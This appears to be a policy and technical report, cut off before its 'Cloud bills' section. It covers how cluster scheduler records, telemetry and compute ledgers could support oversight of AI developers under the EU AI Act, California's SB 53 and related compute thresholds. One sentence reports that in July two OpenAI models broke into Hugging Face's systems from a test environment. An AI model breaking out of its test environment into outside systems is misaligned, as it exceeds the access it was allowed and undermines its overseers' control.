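# Scheduler records and internal compute accounting as evidence for AI oversight

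## What a cluster records and why overseers are interested

AI developers train and run their models on clusters, which are large groups of connected, specialised chips that many teams share. The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, records who started each job, when, on how many chips and how it ended. Developers also keep an internal ledger of how much chip time each team or project has used. They use these records to keep the cluster running and manage its cost. But governments have begun to tie legal duties to the amount of computation used to develop a model, so the records could also serve as evidence about what a developer trained, which models it runs in-house and whether its account of either is accurate.

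A case from December 2026 suggests the kind of claim this evidence would have to support. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used for the company's Claude models. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he said most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer. He did not give a total for any single model or explain how Anthropic had counted. The figure matters because SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for covering a model. McCandlish argued that this threshold misses some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended one ten times lower since June.

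Developers usually keep such figures secret from competitors, so even a ceiling is informative. There is a small precedent in which the company also gave a ceiling but no total. In March 2025 Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced a note by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

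It is hard to say how much weight McCandlish's word should carry on its own. He said that a lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and a company has little reason to invent facts that bring it under more regulation. But the claim also advertises Anthropic's efficiency, and outsiders have little to check it against. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov recalled his earlier guess that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly the compute of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the announcement he halved the number of chips by changing his assumptions about number format, how fully the chips were used and how much text the model was trained on for its size. Both sets of assumptions were reasonable on the public evidence, and the records that could settle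 the matter are held inside the company.

### What the scheduler does

AI clusters train and run models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic those models need, such as GPUs (adapted graphics processors) and Google's TPUs. A server typically holds several accelerators, and a fast network connects the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once. Operators usually measure use in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator reserved for one hour, whether or not it was busy.

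Researchers normally get machines by submitting a job, which is a program together with a request for a certain number of accelerators, often with a time limit. Software called the scheduler holds the queue, ranks waiting jobs by priority, assigns free machines to them and releases the machines afterwards. Two widely used systems for this are Slurm, which is common on scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which came out of cloud computing. The scheduler record is the entry the software keeps for each job.

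The most immediate reason to keep these entries is that there are rarely enough accelerators for everyone, and sharing them fairly requires knowing how much each team has already used. The entries also help engineers find faults. One bad component can stall a training job spread over thousands of chips, and when several jobs fail in the same week, the quickest clue is often a machine they all used.

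Companies also track compute for financial reasons. In an opinion piece on the website of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren, Jacob Feldgoise and Andrew Critch noted that many large companies already log and annotate the compute each project uses, and that the big cloud providers sell their customers tools to do the same. This accounting matters most where one company's chips serve several businesses. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it goes to Google's cloud customers and to uses such as recommender systems. Epoch AI's first-pass guess is that "roughly half" of each company's compute goes to its frontier AI lab. Google and Meta presumably have much better figures in their internal accounts.

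None of these purposes requires a record of which model a job served. Suppose an entry shows that the research team held 4,096 accelerators for 72 hours. A finance department can charge the team for 294,912 accelerator-hours without knowing anything else. An overseer would also want to know whether the job trained a new model, tested an old one or generated data for another, but the only clue in the entry may be the name the researcher gave the job.

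### From chip time to training compute

Overseers also use a different unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train a model. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. Ten thousand H100s running at that rate would take 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real jobs run well below the maximum rate and take longer. A training effort of this size should therefore be easy to find in a scheduler's history, at least if it ran as one large job.

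It may not have done, because training has several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published on the day of McCandlish's statement, describes this stage as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and can use them to resume training or run the model. Running a trained model to get output is called inference.

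Much inference is now run to help train models. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce attempts before they can be rewarded, and developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. According to an Epoch AI piece on compute-based policy, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data, distillation (training one model on another's output) and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that regulatory frameworks often leave this computation out. Someone reading a scheduler's history could once find most of a model's training compute in the biggest job, but may now have to pick out many smaller jobs, some of which look exactly like ordinary use of a model.

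McCandlish's figure is an example of this difficulty. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) described it as the compute of a single training run. backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, reports a later clarification that it includes reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining. It is still unclear how the figure treats distillation. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from a larger Anthropic model. If so, the total depends a good deal on whether some of the larger model's training compute is counted towards the smaller model's.

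The usual argument for focusing on compute is that it is easier to oversee than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* argues that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a highly concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to get hold of. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, add that developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and that third parties such as cloud companies could potentially check it without seeing trade secrets.

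McCandlish thinks computation tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He wants regulators to look also at what models can do and at how fast AI speeds up research. On LessWrong, backslashN was gloomier, concluding that international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters are in trouble if frontier models need so little compute. Nesov was less sure. He guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with this year's gains in efficiency.

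This is a serious objection to using a compute threshold as the only trigger for regulation. The smaller a training run is relative to the cluster, the harder it is to notice from outside, for example through chip purchases or electricity use. Internal records then become more valuable, since few other sources would show the run at all, but they also become easier to falsify, because a modest run is easier to pass off as something else.

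### Three uses and what they require

The most direct use of scheduler records is reporting how much compute a training run took. Developers can estimate this in advance, and *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies share the expected compute of a frontier training run in FLOP and its expected start and end dates, among other items. Afterwards, the scheduler's entries can show how much compute the run actually used. To back up McCandlish's statement, Anthropic would need such a total for every Claude model released in 2026, calculated under one stated rule. It would also need a list of those models, because the statement is about "most" of them. That wording allows exceptions, and Nesov points out that it is compatible with Anthropic's strongest released models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

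Tracking internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, is a different task. 机器之心 reported that the charts Kaplan published include three models marked as internal, from August, September and November 2026, none of which Anthropic had released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. McCandlish spoke only of released models, so his statement does not cover these three. An overseer would learn little about what they were doing from total accelerator-hours, since a capable model can do consequential work on a small number of chips. The record has to show which checkpoint was running, for whom, and for what purpose.

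The remaining use is supporting an audit, where an outsider checks the developer's account. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this division of labour in California's law, under which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. For training compute, Erben and colleagues distinguish confirming the amount a developer has declared from finding training runs it never declared. Accurate records help a lot with confirming declared amounts but much less with finding undeclared runs, because an auditor could confirm every entry in a log and still not know that someone had removed another.

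An audit therefore needs some proof that the records are complete, and a cluster's total available compute provides a figure to check them against. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators has exactly 240,000 accelerator-hours available in a day. Recorded jobs, idle time and repairs should add up to that number, and any shortfall needs an explanation. The check depends on an accurate count of accelerators, though, so a developer with an undisclosed second cluster would pass it easily.

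### The missing accounting standard

Jackson and her co-authors wanted shared accounting rules for compute. CSET's list of publications records that their piece first appeared in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, and its place in the list suggests a date no later than April 2023. They observed that companies track money under generally accepted accounting principles, which let investors compare firms, but that compute was not measured consistently across the industry or sometimes even between the divisions of one company. Developers who reported the cost of a final training run usually left out the runs before it. Jackson and her co-authors asked standards bodies, naming NIST, ISO and the IEEE, to work with the large companies that already had internal practices and turn those practices into a common standard.

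More than three years later, no such standard appears to exist, though there are related ones. ISO (2026), a technical specification published in June, gives guidance on what affects the efficiency of model training and how to improve it. IEEE's *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement*, a project approved in September 2025, will cover the emissions from training a model. A developer could follow both and still have no agreed way to state how much computation went into a model. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no standardised method for measuring training compute across different model designs and ways of training.

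There is guidance on counting compute, but the two main sets disagree about what to include. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Its *Measuring Training Compute* tells developers to leave out versions and branches of a model that they later discarded, on the ground that nothing from them is explicitly included in the final model. It also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, also allow reasonable estimates, but they start from the principle of counting all the compute a project expends, with exceptions for existing open resources and for work done only to reduce risks to society. They describe the Forum as representing industry interests, and when they wrote, they knew of no openly available guidelines other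 than the Forum's.

The disagreement can decide whether a law applies. A hypothetical developer's records might show 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ for an abandoned branch. Under the Forum's rule, the total is 8 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. If the abandoned branch counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. The scheduler's entries are the same in both cases, and nobody has misreported anything. Casper, Bailey and Schreier also want developers to provide itemised accounts. That seems the more urgent reform, since it would let a regulator calculate the total under either rule.

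## What regulators ask developers to report and keep

Regulators currently ask for much less than an itemised account of compute. The European Union asks developers for the total compute used for each large model and a description of how they calculated it. California uses a compute total to decide which models its law covers, but does not require developers to report it. Neither requires developers to keep the scheduler entries behind the total, so a developer could comply and still have few records to show an auditor a year later.

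### The figure the EU asks for

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 51 creates a stricter class for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

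The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a much lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to be among the most advanced, but its developer can argue otherwise. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter class, but it has to make the case on other grounds, such as the model's capabilities.

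Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company. The notice should give the total compute to two significant figures (the guidelines' example is 2.3 × 10²⁵) and describe how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in the estimate, which is larger than the error from rounding.

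The guidelines also expect developers whose estimate falls below the line to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute for the whole life of the model, a less visible duty that may be harder to meet. Suppose a developer plans a pretraining run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and sends no notice. Months later, before release, it approves another 3 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning. The total will now reach 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the two weeks for giving notice begin when the developer knows this. It cannot restart the count by renaming the new version, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining as work on the same model. The company therefore has to keep a running total for each model across teams and months, which a ledger that only adds up accelerator-hours by team would not provide.

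Article 53 applies to many more companies. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model, except some that release their models openly, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. Erben and colleagues identify the items related to compute: the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers do not have to publish any of this, but they must provide it if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, requests it.

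### The AI Office's first requests

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91 and impose fines under Article 101, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August. The fullest account is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models before the EU authorities. He thought the document's title, "Simple request for information", undersold it. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55, which covers risk assessment, incident reporting and security.

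Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than thirty and that a company giving misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

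It is not clear from these accounts whether the AI Office asked anyone for a compute total, though it may have had to, at least indirectly. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects developers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A developer can hardly have done that without estimating its training compute, so each company that did the check should have a written estimate. The job records behind the estimate may no longer exist.

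### When to notify

The two-week limit in Article 52 depends on when a developer "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues identified six points in a typical development process at which the developer's knowledge improves. The table gives the timing of each point and the records that a developer would normally have by then.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Records likely to exist |
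|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough design and size; the most compute it could use | Chip orders, cloud contracts, budget requests |
| Architecture design | 1–3 months before | Model design, amount of data, preliminary plan | Design documents, first compute budget |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design; a better estimate from smaller runs | Scheduler records and results of the smaller runs |
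| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the accelerators set aside | Approved allocation, cluster reservation, written estimate |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual speed and use of the accelerators | First scheduler entries for the main run, telemetry |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The final total | Complete job history and usage accounts |

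Early notice gives a regulator time to prepare but comes with a poor estimate. Notice at the end of training comes with the most accurate estimate, but too late for the regulator to act beforehand. Erben and colleagues prefer the fourth point, when the company has committed its accelerators but has not yet used most of the compute. They date this point inconsistently, giving a few days to two weeks before training in their table but saying in their summary that allocation decisions are typically final three to four weeks before. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about how developers plan, so the dates are best treated as rough.

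Erben and colleagues would also ask for more than the Commission did. At the fourth point, a developer could report the number and type of accelerators for each phase, the number format, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind its estimate. A regulator could use these inputs to redo the calculation, which is difficult with only a total and a description of the method. They recommend a fuller report once training is complete, and another when the model is final.

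The Commission similarly tells developers in its guidelines to estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run begins, reasoning that they plan and reserve compute before then. The timing matters because a large cluster can quickly cross the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. xAI's cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100 chips by July 2024. At 40% of their peak rate, those chips would perform that many operations in about three days. A developer with a cluster that size that waited until training started, and then took the full two weeks to send its notice, would send it well after the model had crossed the threshold.

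An overseer checking whether a notice was on time would want to know when the company approved the run. Scheduler records show when the main job entered the queue and when it started, but the decision came earlier, and the evidence for it is in budget approvals, reservations and planning documents. Developers who want to prove that they notified promptly should keep those records too.

When a developer updates a model continuously, adding compute in small amounts, the training may have no clear start or finish and no obvious moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should then arise when the developer commits to a pattern of training that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. This seems workable, but it makes the duty depend on the developer's own forecast.

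### Thresholds in US law

California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. A company can also come under the law before reaching the threshold if it has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute.

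The wording on later changes creates a problem for a company that builds on another developer's model. If the original developer's compute counts towards the total, the company cannot calculate that total from its own scheduler records alone. It would also need the original developer's compute figure, which that developer may never have published.

SB 53 uses training compute to determine whether its duties apply to a developer, but does not require the developer to report the total. Before releasing a covered model, the developer has to publish information such as the model's intended uses, and the largest companies also have to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. A company that believes its model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train can conclude that it has nothing to file, and California will not routinely see the calculation.

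*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, lists New York and Illinois with California as states that have enacted laws on frontier AI. Both also use the 10²⁶ compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the three states' measures all focus on getting developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, so compute again triggers the requirements. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also had a cost test, covering models whose compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. A cost test would make the finance department's ledger and the company's internal price for an accelerator-hour part of the evidence.

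SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether and how to update the law's definitions. The legislature would have to make any change. *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, still listed which companies the law should cover as one of the choices facing the state.

The federal government once asked for more under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report ongoing and planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations. According to Erben and colleagues, companies also had to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but had not finished the rule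 when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The hardware rule had an advantage over the current laws, because developers can dispute which jobs count towards a model much more easily than how many accelerators they have. A regulator holding both figures would at least know the largest total the cluster could have produced.

### The dispute over where to set the threshold

In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed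 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Anthropic's first public defence of the draft did not really address this. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft took its "risk thresholds" from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But those thresholds are levels of harm, not amounts of compute.

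On 4 December, according to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. In that incident, in July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. The lower threshold would apply to large developers, and McCandlish expected it to cover more Claude models because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals.

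If McCandlish's figures are right, most of this year's Claude models are either below the proposed threshold or less than ten times above it, so Sacks's hundredfold gap is too large for at least one leading developer.

Sacks has a stronger argument on cost. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and a trend in which a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. At that rate, the same training would cost under $4 million by 2026, which many start-ups could afford. The usual remedy is to add a test of company size, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. How the federal bill defines a large developer therefore probably matters more to start-ups than whether the threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

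In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU instead raise its threshold to 10²⁶, because the AI Office has limited staff and they thought it should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They were very unsure how large the burden would be, and their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026 ran from 25 to about 2,000. They also warned that if algorithms improved faster than training runs grew, regulators might have to lower the threshold. McCandlish's account of the past year sounds much like that scenario. The Commission can adjust the threshold in either direction without a new law, and it can classify an individual model that falls below it.

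A lower threshold would also make the records harder to use, because shorter runs are easier to overlook in a crowded job history. On the 100,000-chip cluster described above, a run of 10²⁶ operations lasts about a month, compared with three days for 10²⁵.

Some developers are considering a different measure. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that developers set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so using it would address part of McCandlish's complaint. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, and an overseer could not calculate it from scheduler records.

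### What developers have to keep

The AI Act requires documentation, and SB 53 requires developers who redact their published documents to keep the full versions for five years. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice are expected to keep old versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. None of these provisions mentions scheduler entries, so a company can follow all of them while its cluster software routinely deletes old job records.

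Regulators have reasonable grounds for not requiring developers to submit every record. Erben and colleagues point out that in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so a log for each chip would be unwieldy to submit. They suggest that regulators accept the total running time, along with averages for the number of accelerators in use and their utilisation. This argument applies only to what developers submit, not to what they keep. Job records take up little space next to a model's checkpoints, so requiring developers to keep them for a few years would cost little. It would also mean that the records still exist if a regulator requests them under Article 91.

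The table sets out the main duties, including the revoked federal order, and the records that could support each of them.

| Duty | Figure owed | Record that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification (Article 52) | Total training compute to two significant figures, with the method | Approved allocation and written estimate; later, the model's job records |
| EU monitoring below 10²⁵ (Commission guidelines) | None until the developer knows the total will cross the line | Running total for each model, including work after pretraining |
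| EU technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Compute, training time and energy use | Job start and end times, accelerator-hours, power readings |
| EU information request (Article 91) | Whatever the AI Office asks for | Technical documentation, and job records if the developer has kept them |
| California's SB 53 | None; the developer decides whether its model exceeds 10²⁶ | Job records for the original run and all later training |
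| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training above 10²⁶ operations; clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | Training plans and job records; hardware inventory |

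## What job logs and usage accounts contain

An hour of training on one accelerator can leave traces in the scheduler's history, the hardware measurements, the training program's log, the team's usage account and, if the developer rents its chips, a cloud bill. Different software produces each record for a different purpose, and a figure missing from one is often in another. An overseer checking a compute total will usually need several of these records.

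Frontier developers have published very little about their own records of this kind. In January 2021 OpenAI described a Kubernetes cluster of 7,500 servers and explained how it divided the machines among teams. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta named its in-house scheduler, MAST, and reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its largest model. Meta engineers also published an analysis of about four million jobs on two research clusters that ran on Slurm, so at least one large developer has kept a job history good enough to study. None of these publications lists the fields in a job record or gives the company's retention period. Most of what follows therefore comes from the public manuals for Slurm and Kubernetes, and from universities and cloud companies that use them, though a frontier developer's records may well be better.

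### A Slurm entry, field by field

SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists more than a hundred fields in its manual for *sacct*, the command that retrieves Slurm's job records. The table shows twelve of them for an invented job, which could be the one in the earlier example, where a research team held 4,096 accelerators for 72 hours.

| Field | Invented value | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
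| JobID | `4821907` | Slurm |
| User | `dlopez` | Slurm, from the person's login |
| Account | `research` | The person, from the accounts open to them |
| JobName | `run_b2` | The person |
| Submit | `2026-03-02T09:14:07` | Slurm |
| Start | `2026-03-02T21:40:31` | Slurm |
| End | `2026-03-05T21:40:31` | Slurm |
| Timelimit | `3-00:00:00` | The person, up to any maximum the operator sets |
| AllocNodes | `512` | Slurm, to meet the person's request |
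| AllocTRES | `gres/gpu=4096` (abridged) | Slurm, to meet the person's request |
| State | `TIMEOUT` | Slurm |
| Comment | `project-id:atlas-2-pretrain` | The person |

The researcher submitted the job on the morning of 2 March, and it waited more than twelve hours for machines. It then ran for three days until Slurm stopped it at its time limit and recorded the state as TIMEOUT. The training may still have gone as planned, because researchers often split a long run into a chain of time-limited jobs, each of which starts from the last one's checkpoint. The state COMPLETED would be no more informative about the model, because Slurm gives it to any job whose processes all end without an error.

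AllocNodes is the number of servers, which Slurm calls nodes. AllocTRES lists the "trackable resources" that Slurm reserved on them, in this case eight accelerators on each of 512 servers. Multiplying the number of accelerators by the time between Start and End gives the job's accelerator-hours.

The account normally identifies a team, and the comment is free text. AWS Labs' *Job Tagging Strategy (Project-ID)*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud business, recommends recording the product, version and stage of work in the comment, for example "llm-v2.1-rlhf". A developer that did this consistently would have a good first indication of which jobs served which model. But Slurm does not check the text, and researchers can bypass the script that AWS Labs offers for enforcing the format. Slurm also discards the comment unless the operator chooses to store it, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*,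 the manual for Slurm's main settings file.

Administrators can change even some of the fields that Slurm fills in. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the documentation for the administrators' tool, lists the comment and the trackable resources among the fields they can change after a job ends.

### What the entry leaves out

Slurm has no dedicated field for the model a job trained, the data it used or the purpose of the work. In *Job categories for reporting*, Davis (2018), an administrator, told SchedMD's support staff that he wanted to separate machine learning from computational chemistry in his site's reports but could find nothing obvious in the documentation for this. They suggested the wckey, or workload characterisation key, a label that a site can define however it likes. A developer could use it to mark every job as pretraining, evaluation or data generation. The AWS logs of completed Slurm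 jobs include fields for the wckey and the account, but either can be blank.

Other fields offer indirect clues. Slurm records the full command the researcher typed and the directory where the job ran. If the operator has turned the option on, Slurm also saves the batch script, the file of instructions that starts the job, which may contain the location of a dataset or checkpoint. An auditor would probably learn more from this script than from any other part of the entry.

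Slurm does not track accelerators by default. The standard list in SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* includes processors, memory and servers. Operators have to add accelerators themselves, and add each type separately if they want to tell them apart. One site got no usage figures for its GPUs until it changed this setting, according to the SchedMD support ticket *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*. Its entries then showed the number and type of GPUs.

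Slurm records on a University of Chicago cluster show how many GPUs a job used but not which model, according to *Value Delivered*, the operators' web page estimating what the cluster's work would have cost in the cloud. The operators therefore price all the GPU-hours in a period (about 810,000 so far in 2026) at the average rate for the chips installed at the time. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is probably too low, because demand is highest for the newest chips. The missing information would cause a larger error in an estimate of total compute, since the fleet has included both A40s and H200s, and an H200 can perform more than six times as many operations a second as an A40.

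Slurm also records the names of the servers each job used, so an operator with a dated hardware inventory may be able to look up what those servers contained at the time. AWS makes this easier by adding each server's type to its job logs.

### Kubernetes

Slurm is designed to keep a job history, but a Kubernetes cluster mainly tracks what is running now. It describes a task as a Job, which starts one or more pods (packaged programs that run together on a server). Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* explains that users and administrators can set a timer that deletes a Job and its pods after the Job ends. Kubernetes also logs events, such as the start of a pod, but keeps them for one hour by default, according to Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins*. A developer that wants a history of its Kubernetes jobs has to copy the details into another system before Kubernetes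 deletes them.

Kubernetes lets users attach labels to their workloads. A sample scheme from AWS Labs suggests labels for the team, the project and the type of workload, such as training, inference or data preparation. An overseer would probably want the workload label most, but it is optional in the scheme. A researcher could also label a Job correctly and still leave its hours unassigned, because pods do not automatically inherit their Job's labels and the cost-tracking software in the AWS Labs guide reads only pod labels.

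### Allocated time and used time

A scheduler entry shows how long a job held its accelerators, which can be much longer than the accelerators spent calculating. They sit idle while a program loads data, saves a checkpoint or waits for a faulty server. An overseer needs telemetry to find out how busy they were.

On Nvidia chips, a common source of usage measurements is the company's Data Center GPU Manager. It runs continuously but has no information about when a job starts or ends, so operators have to connect it to the scheduler. Nvidia illustrates this with a job from April 2019 that held eight GPUs for 49 minutes. The first GPU was busy 59% of the time on average, and its power draw ranged from 42 to 329 watts. The scheduler entry would have been the same whether all eight GPUs were busy or idle throughout the job.

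A chip can also be "busy" in several senses. The *DCGM Metrics Reference* from the Kempner Institute, an AI research institute at Harvard, lists separate measurements for a chip's general processing units and its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training. A chip can score highly on the first measurement while its tensor cores are often waiting for data. The tensor-core figure is the better guide to how much training took place, but it may not be available. In Run:ai, Nvidia's software for managing AI workloads, operators have to enable these detailed measurements, according to Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics*.

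Slurm can record the energy each job used, which could help with the EU's technical documentation, but it doesn't collect energy data by default. SchedMD warns that the figure is accurate only if no other job was using the same servers. Large training runs probably meet this condition, but small experiments are less likely to because they may share a server.

### Usage accounts

Usage accounts vary in how much detail they keep. According to AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod*, the company's service for running AI clusters on Kubernetes produces a summary for each team and a more detailed report for each task. In its example, a team used 200 GPU-hours of one server type, 170 from its own quota and 30 from idle machines it borrowed. The detailed report is more useful to an overseer because it includes tasks that the system interrupted to make room for others,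 and interrupted training can still have contributed to a model.

Slurm can report totals by account too, and administrators can nest accounts so that each group's total counts towards its department's. Slurm's "billing" figure is a weighted sum of the resources a job reserved, though it is easily mistaken for accelerator-hours. Each operator chooses the weights, and if the operator sets none, Slurm counts only ordinary processors. In the support ticket mentioned above, a job with one GPU and 14 processors had a billing figure of 28. An auditor who receives a ledger in billing units should also ask for the weights.

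### Training logs and experiment trackers

The training program usually keeps its own log. Many researchers also use an experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases or MLflow, to collect the settings and results of their runs in one place. These records can include details missing from the scheduler's records, such as the model's design, the dataset, the number of training steps and sometimes an estimate of the operations performed. Their quality depends on what each researcher chose to log.

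These records can be incomplete, as one small project shows. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, trained models to read drawings of molecules and later tried to account for the compute. They took the number of operations for about 25 runs from a field that the training software had filled in, which gave a total of roughly 1.1 × 10²⁰. The timing logs were less complete. The surviving logs covered about 318 of an estimated 370 to 410 hours, so between 14% and 22% of the time had no log. The runs without a recorded time included one of the ten largest.

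The researchers also declined to calculate how efficiently the runs used their chips, partly because they had no verified count of the accelerators. A Slurm entry that tracked GPUs would have supplied that count. The count matters because running time alone was a poor guide to computation. The longest recorded run took 37.9 hours but performed less than a third as many operations as one that took 22.9 hours.

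Guan and colleagues work at a battery company, and their whole project used about a thousandth of the European Commission's compute threshold for a general-purpose model. A frontier developer with a dedicated infrastructure team should keep better logs. But the logs of its early experiments may be much like these, and an accounting rule that includes abandoned branches would depend on those logs.

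### Cloud bills

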